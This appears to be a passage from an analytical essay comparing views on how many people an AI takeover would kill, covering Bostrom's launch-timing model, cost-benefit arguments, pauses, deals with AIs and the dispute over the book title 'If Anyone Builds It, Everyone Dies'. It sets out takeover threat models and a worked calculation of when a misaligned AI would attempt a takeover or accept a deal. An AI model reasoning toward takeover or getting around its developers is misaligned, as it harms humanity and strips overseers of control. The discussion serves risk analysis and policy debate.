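In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations, a surprising omission given how much Bostrom's earlier work did to make people care about them. He calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" because, if policymakers took the numbers at face value and adopted a reckless policy, Bostrom could disown it by saying that he had only worked out what one ethical view implies.

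Häggström also thinks the model ignores what living people want. He predicts that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it seems far more likely than most people accepting a risk anywhere near 97%. Expecting a lower death toll would do little to change such a refusal, because someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of death could accept at most a 2% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity.

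His third complaint is that a company launching a superintelligence would decide for everyone, whereas a heart patient consents to the operation. Häggström says that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, but that the developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This seems right whatever the death toll, because people who survived a takeover would still have lost control of their future without agreeing to the risk.

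Bostrom does consider that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and that young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, but he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this covers only concern for people already alive.

Readers of the paper disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Some cited climate rules that cover the coming decades and plans to store nuclear waste for centuries, while others cited falling birth rates and the debts that governments leave to their successors. Bostrom also said in the discussion that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than all possible future people equally. This is evidence that w, the formula's weight on present deaths, is fairly high, but not that it is 1. Even a w of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the weight for the long term, and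 people can want humanity to continue without caring how many galaxies it settles.

Another reader drew a more disturbing conclusion from Bostrom's use of p(doom) for the share of people killed. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. In the simple model, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find it monstrous to plan to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest.

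The reader then added a small concern for future generations. If 3% of people survive, they can have children and rebuild, but a 97% chance of extinction will probably leave nobody to do so. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should therefore think Bostrom's gamble worse than the monstrous plan. The reader applied the same reasoning to the timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch time in the model is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%, because life expectancy would then be 774 years.

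Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and his later models add some of what it omits. He also said that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if both had the same expected results. And some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

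His second point weakens the objection considerably. The 97% plan is horrifying largely because it deliberately kills some people to benefit others. A gamble that gives everyone the same risk and the same chance of gaining doesn't do that, and neither does a risky operation. But the objection still succeeds against using average years as the only measure of a takeover. In the table above, a takeover that kills 90% of humanity and gives the rest 1,400 years counts as less bad than one that kills nobody and leaves everyone with an ordinary lifespan, a ranking hardly anyone would accept.

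Bostrom has told readers that he thinks of the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethical position. The paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and it lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from secret military projects to a ban that nobody ever lifts. These are real limits, but the paper also ends with advice to move quickly towards AGI, so Häggström's worry about how people will use it is fair.

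### The same model with future generations included

A small change to Bostrom's timing formula shows how different the answer could be if future generations count. Instead of the yearly chance that a person dies, use the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity for good. Suppose this is 0.1%, that a well-behaved superintelligence would remove the danger, and that takeover risk again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch is when the risk of takeover reaches

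0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0513) ≈ 1.9%

where 0.0513 is the continuous rate equivalent to 5% a year. That takes about 64 years, compared with 8.8 when only the lives of people now alive count.

Likely survival barely changes the best delay if value is linear. If humans kept a billionth of the endowment after a takeover, the delay would shorten by less than a second. If value is bounded and survivors keep 44% of it, the delay falls to about 52 years. Survival changes the delay by about a decade at most in these examples, much less than the half century or more that depends on whether future people count.

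The 64-year delay depends on the 0.1% figure, which is a guess, and on safety research continuing to make progress for decades without access to the systems it is meant to make safe. The delay would be shorter if the background danger were higher or if research stopped making progress, so 64 years should not be taken as a recommendation.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that voters would reject the usual longtermist case, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because it implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. They propose that governments instead use cost-benefit analysis, the standard method for comparing what a policy costs with what its benefits are worth to the people it affects.

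Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and combine them as

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

which is about 1.85% per decade if the danger is constant. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population over that decade, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. That is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. On these figures, they argue, governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all.

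Ord's 10% is the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, which includes disempowerment, but Shulman and Thornley treat every such catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people. Shulman has agreed with Christiano that most people would die in only about half of takeovers. Halving the 10% to 5% lowers an American's ten-year risk of dying in a catastrophe from about 1% to about 0.7%. If AI catastrophes killed nobody, the risk from pandemics and nuclear war would still be about 0.45%.

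This correction is smaller than the uncertainty about AI. Ord's 10% estimate combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. That timetable now looks much too slow, and a faster one would put far more of the risk in this decade.

The case for prevention stays strong with much lower numbers than Shlegeris's 35%. Suppose the chance of takeover is 5% and a takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people. The expected death toll is

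0.05 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 200 million

The expected number of deaths would be 360 million if a takeover killed 90% of people, and 40 million if it killed 10%. Even the lower figure is about two-thirds of all the deaths in the world in a year.

To compare this with the cost of a policy, a government needs to put a value on preventing a death. American agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. Suppose a $100 billion programme would lower the chance of takeover from 5% to 4.9%. If a takeover would kill half of the 340 million Americans, the programme would prevent 170,000 expected American deaths, worth $1.7 trillion. It would still be worth its cost if a takeover killed only 3% of Americans.

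A participant in the 2023 exchange made a similar point about a house that might flood this week. The owner would take precautions whether the chance was 30% or 80%, and would not do twice as much work if the chance doubled. When a measure is clearly worthwhile either way, the exact death toll does not affect the decision. Nobody has good evidence on the harder question of whether $100 billion would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

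Cost-benefit analysis is harder to apply to a takeover that kills nobody, because a government would have to decide what self-government is worth to its citizens. Shulman and Thornley's argument rests on deaths, so likely survival would weaken it more than the longtermist case they want to replace. Countries spend more than $2.5 trillion a year on their armed forces, partly to stop foreign powers from ruling them, although most conquerors would leave most of the population alive. Some of that money protects lives and trade, but the spending suggests that people would pay a great deal to avoid subjection.

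Extinction might also deserve extra weight in such an analysis. Ord disagrees with Shulman and Thornley's view that concern for humanity's survival must rest on the value of future lives. He thinks many moral views would find it especially bad for one generation to bring humanity to an end, partly because of what earlier generations built and handed on. On such views, a takeover that spared even a few million people would avoid this additional loss, so survival would matter for more than the number of lives spared.

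The number of people a takeover would kill matters most when the proposed measure is a long delay. About 62 million people die each year, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent nearly all of those deaths. If it did, and if a takeover would kill half of humanity, a pause that removed the entire 5% risk of takeover would save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than 3.2 years. The limit would be 5.8 years if a takeover killed 90% of people, and about eight months if it killed 10%. A government that counted only present lives would therefore need a fairly good forecast of survival before choosing a pause of several years, but not before paying for safety research.

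## Practice: what likely survival changes in choices and public warnings

The best-known researchers who expect many people to survive a takeover still want the world to work hard to prevent one. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt writes that cutting the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90% to 10% probably shouldn't change what people do much. He cares mostly about the long-run future, which he expects a takeover to ruin even if people survive, so the death toll has little effect on his result in the loss formula. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he called it "totally insane" to rely on an AI sparing people or to think that this possibility makes the situation acceptable.

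Christiano gives more weight to deaths but reaches much the same conclusion, because he finds a chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%. Similarly, an airline that grounds any plane with at least a 1% chance of crashing would keep a plane grounded even if its engineers lowered their estimate from 90% to 10%.

Denkenberger tolerates far more risk. He said developing AGI would become unacceptable at a p(doom) of 80%. The median answer in his poll was 1%, from at most seven respondents. His own p(doom) is 75% if it includes peaceful disempowerment, so developing AGI is narrowly acceptable by his standard.

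His forecasts explain much of the difference. Most of his 75% is disempowerment without mass death, and he thinks an AI in control would probably help end poverty, factory farming and ageing. He also places some value on a universe that AIs settle without humans. He finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence taking direction from biological humans in the long run, and someone who expects humans to lose control eventually has less to gain by refusing AI now. He also worries that a pause before AGI could become permanent and end in population collapse.

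One reader objected that choosing an acceptable p(doom) amounts to choosing how many people to kill, and that a million and a billion are both monstrous answers. Denkenberger replied that billions of people could die in the coming decades without AGI, and that AGI might prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is weaker against peaceful disempowerment than against extinction. But Denkenberger also gives a 15% probability to a catastrophe with mass loss of life. At that probability, if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be 120 million people.

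### Pauses and protective measures

Even Denkenberger wants a pause, but at AGI rather than before it. He thinks the yearly risk from AI becomes large then, so pausing is worthwhile despite other dangers. If the pause never ended, humanity could also still settle the universe by making conscious AGIs or digital copies of human brains.

Likely survival can shorten the best pause considerably for someone who counts only people now alive, but it has little effect for someone with Greenblatt's priorities. Governments can decide the length later, because negotiating the power to pause doesn't commit anyone to a particular length. In *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Raemon (2025) argues that a global moratorium would take years to arrange, so people should start pushing for one now.

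Measures that reduce deaths without preventing takeover become more valuable if humans are likely to survive. Redwood Research notes that some measures could reduce the deaths from failed takeover attempts even if an AI eventually won. Plausible examples are stocks of protective masks and better air filtering, in case an AI started a pandemic.

How many people masks save in the long run depends on what happens after the pandemic. Greenblatt expects industrial growth after a takeover to kill about 30% of people on average, so someone saved by a mask would have roughly a 70% chance of surviving that growth. The reader who doubted that an AI would care even slightly about humans would put the chance nearer 10%. On those figures, masks would save about seven times as many people in the long run if Greenblatt is right as they would if that reader is right.

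These measures still compete with prevention for money. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20% and a takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people. One programme would lower the death toll from 50% to 45%, and another would lower the chance of takeover from 20% to 18%. Their effects on expected deaths are the same:

0.20 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 80 million

0.02 × 0.50 × 8 billion = 80 million

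The second programme also gives humanity an extra 2% chance of keeping control of its future, so it is better unless the first is cheaper or more likely to work. Pandemic defences may be both, and they would also protect people from human attackers and natural diseases. They could even make a takeover less likely by weakening a threat that an AI might use to make governments surrender.

### Slight kindness as a fallback

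If full alignment is too difficult, developers might try to make an AI just kind enough to let people live, though Soares thinks this would be almost as hard.

He and Yudkowsky give their reasons in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. An AI could have many motives for acting nicely 95% of the time, so that behaviour doesn't make it 95% nice. Even a motive that resembled care might have terrible results. An AI could value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. It could copy people into a computer and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system might rule the rest forever. Or it could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

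Greenblatt, like Christiano, thinks ordinary human kindness would be enough. In the discussion of *The title is reasonable*, he doubts that if humans met intelligent aliens who wanted to be left alone, they would do anything the aliens considered as bad as death. Soares answers that people would look for slavery or terrible suffering among the aliens and step in if they found it. Both could be right, since humans could end slavery without killing the aliens or changing them beyond recognition.

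The dispute leaves only a narrow case for pursuing kindness as a separate goal. If Soares is right, developers who could make an AI slightly kind could nearly achieve full alignment, and should aim for that instead. If slight kindness usually arises by default, extra work on it adds little. The work is most useful if kindness is uncertain but fairly easy to influence. A participant in the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* finds something like this plausible, suggesting that human-like attitudes from training, or minimally successful alignment work, might be enough to prevent human extinction while AIs took nearly the whole universe.

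A failed attempt could also do harm if it left an AI with strong wishes about what humans should be like. An AI that strongly wanted people to be cheerful might rewrite their minds, whereas an indifferent one would have no reason to.

Training an AI to be patient has a similar drawback. A patient AI would be more likely to spare people after a takeover, but also more likely to attempt one and less willing to accept a deal instead. Someone who cares mainly about preventing takeover might therefore prefer an impatient AI.

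### Deals with AIs

Since nobody could enforce an AI's promise to spare people after a takeover, developers could instead offer it something now in return for cooperating. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for doing this with wishes that take few resources to grant. If an AI can satisfy such a wish only by getting around its developers, it has a reason to do so. Redwood Research compares these wishes to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly.

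Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, has a 10% chance of success, and gets nothing if it fails. The attempt is worth 10 to it on average, so it should accept any guaranteed offer worth more than 10. If its wants are modest, its developers might be able to offer something worth 90 while giving up little, and the AI should refuse any takeover with less than a 90% chance of success. If it wants galaxies and values them in proportion to their number, the developers would have to promise it more than a tenth of those it would gain from a successful takeover.

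If people care mainly about staying alive, likely survival could lower what they are willing to offer the AI, but it doesn't change the AI's side of this calculation. The AI would also have to trust the developers, who could retrain it or switch it off after it cooperated.

### The 2023 dispute over warnings

A person can support every measure against takeover and still object to how others argue for it. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman pointed out that Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill them all, which Shulman thought was false. He believed most people care more about their families' lives than about distant galaxies, so he argued that anyone who used the claim to win their support without believing it would be deceiving them.

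Shulman also worried about unintentional error. For someone like Soares, who cares most about the cosmic endowment, the prediction that everyone will die is useful for recruiting people with other priorities. Shulman wanted to know that Soares had checked this prediction as carefully as he would check an inconvenient claim. He said that climate activists, similarly, should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

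Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. His essay was only about an AI that is indifferent to people, and he added a note at the start to make this clearer. He expected something he would call death, and he argued that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that an AI would confine people to the Solar System with primitive technology.

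That is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, since Soares believed what he said, but a weaker one to the charge of carelessness. He acknowledged that he had given limited attention to how people might survive because he was focused on making the universe's future wonderful. Shulman accepted the clarification but still thought Soares had left out important reasons for an AI to spare people, including trade.

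Others worried that talking about survival would make people complacent. The critic who had questioned Christiano's comparison of death tolls feared that his talk of kindness would make the other 50% sound too pleasant. The critic first defended "everyone dies" as the kind of simplification that adults offer children, then regretted the comparison. Christiano replied that he objected to the message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming, and that nobody should insist on such simplifications when arguing with adults. Another participant thought 50% might motivate people more than 90%, because they would feel more able to improve their chances.

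A warning can avoid both problems by mentioning the survivors and what they would lose. Christiano does this by putting "no control over the future" next to the 50% chance of death.

### What the public thinks about extinction

Experiments offer some evidence on what most people value. The best-known are in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

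Someone who counted only deaths would choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who cared mostly about future generations would choose the second, because the surviving 20% of humanity could recover and have descendants. In the basic version of the question, fewer than a quarter of people chose the second. The researchers concluded that participants were thinking mainly about immediate death and suffering, which supports Shulman's view of how ordinary listeners are likely to understand a warning about extinction.

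The share of people who chose the second difference rose to just under half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It also rose when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and it reached about three-quarters when they told people that a surviving humanity would enjoy a future far better than today. These results give some support to Soares's guess that people would change their minds on reflection. But many of them might be satisfied with a happy Earth that lasted for a million years, even if humanity never reached distant galaxies.

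The experiments also differ from a takeover in that survivors of the 80% catastrophe can rebuild and govern themselves, which survivors of a takeover can't do. A better test would tell some people that a takeover would kill everyone and others that it would kill half and leave the rest without control, then ask both groups how large a risk they would accept.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The study didn't test whether people become less concerned when they hear that an AI takeover might leave survivors.

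### The title of the 2025 book

The argument over warnings resumed when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed. They still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone.

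Many reviewers judged the book's title as a literal prediction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats whether the title is true as the only question that matters. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls it an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables and vague theory.

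Raemon defends the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although he is less confident than they are that everyone would die. He puts the chance of that at about 60%, and the chance of a catastrophe with no recovery at about 80%. He compares the book to an imaginary one from the 1950s called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All". He thinks that title would have been wrong, but its writers would not have been unreasonable if they had argued for it openly and explained that a war with survivors would also be terrible. He also considers a title closer to "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", which more AI safety researchers could have supported.

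Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, replied that a claim of more than 98% is very hard to defend on such an uncertain subject. He thinks a claim of more than 20% is much easier to defend and would support many of the same conclusions.

Greenblatt thinks the possibility of survivors makes the title literally wrong. In the discussion of *The title is reasonable*, he argues that careful readers who notice one weak argument may dismiss the others. He especially worries about losing employees of AI companies, who he thinks could reduce the danger somewhat if they cared more about it. An overconfident title also makes it harder for people like him to join a campaign, because they have to explain which part they don't believe. He would rather say that a takeover would be extremely bad and probably kill billions.

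Soares replied that he counts more outcomes as death than Greenblatt does. He includes an AI turning humans into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves, and an AI selling stored copies of people to aliens. A short title can't cover such possibilities, and he thinks mentioning them would confuse most readers. If critics reject the title because aliens might buy copies of people, he wants them to say so plainly.

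Greenblatt was willing to count unwanted copying and horrifying alterations as death, but he still expected some humans to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers. So he and Soares disagree about what would happen, not only about what "death" means.

There is also a tactical case for the title. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recalls asking the Machine Intelligence Research Institute why he should fund it rather than better-connected groups. Its answer was "moral clarity". Raemon says that Yudkowsky and Soares spent about eight years toning down their message, with poor results from their point of view. He thinks an extreme wing can help a movement by making moderate proposals sound more acceptable. The benefits he describes come mainly from people new to the subject, and it is hard to say whether those benefits outweigh the losses that concern Greenblatt,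 which come from people who already know it well.

### Violent takeover and p(doom)

Greenblatt has another way to avoid overstating the death toll. He prefers to discuss the chance of "violent misaligned AI takeover", where "violent" means that many people die or are harmed. This wording doesn't imply extinction, and it describes something almost everyone wants to avoid. But it leaves out bloodless takeovers, which make up most of what Denkenberger fears.

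In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, Nesov complains about a similar omission. People often use "doom" only for the very worst outcomes, so a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone could publicly give the lower number while expecting AIs to take nearly everything beyond the Solar System. Nesov cites Ben Mann of Anthropic, who said in an interview that his "x-risk" probability was between 0% and 10%. Nesov thinks this would be unusually optimistic if Mann was using Bostrom's definition, which includes disempowerment as well as extinction.

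The ambiguity can also exaggerate the danger of death. Nesov points out that a person who announces a very high p(doom) might privately put extinction at only 50% and expect disempowerment in most other cases.

To see how far the terms can diverge, imagine a forecaster who gives a 5% chance that an AI kills everyone, a 10% chance that it takes over violently and leaves survivors, and a 20% chance that it takes over without bloodshed. Suppose every takeover would permanently ruin most of humanity's potential. The forecaster could then report any of these numbers:

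| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% |
| Violent takeover | 15% |
| Existential catastrophe | 35% |
| p(doom) | Anywhere from 5% to 35%, depending on the definition |

Nesov recommends avoiding the word "doom" and stating one's view of permanent disempowerment directly. Some readers of his essay thought "existential risk" was equally misleading, because a war is "existential" for a country only if it could destroy the country, not if it would merely limit its growth. If a listener wants to know whether their family would live, the most useful answer would be a forecast such as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and a 30% chance that it takes control and leaves survivors".
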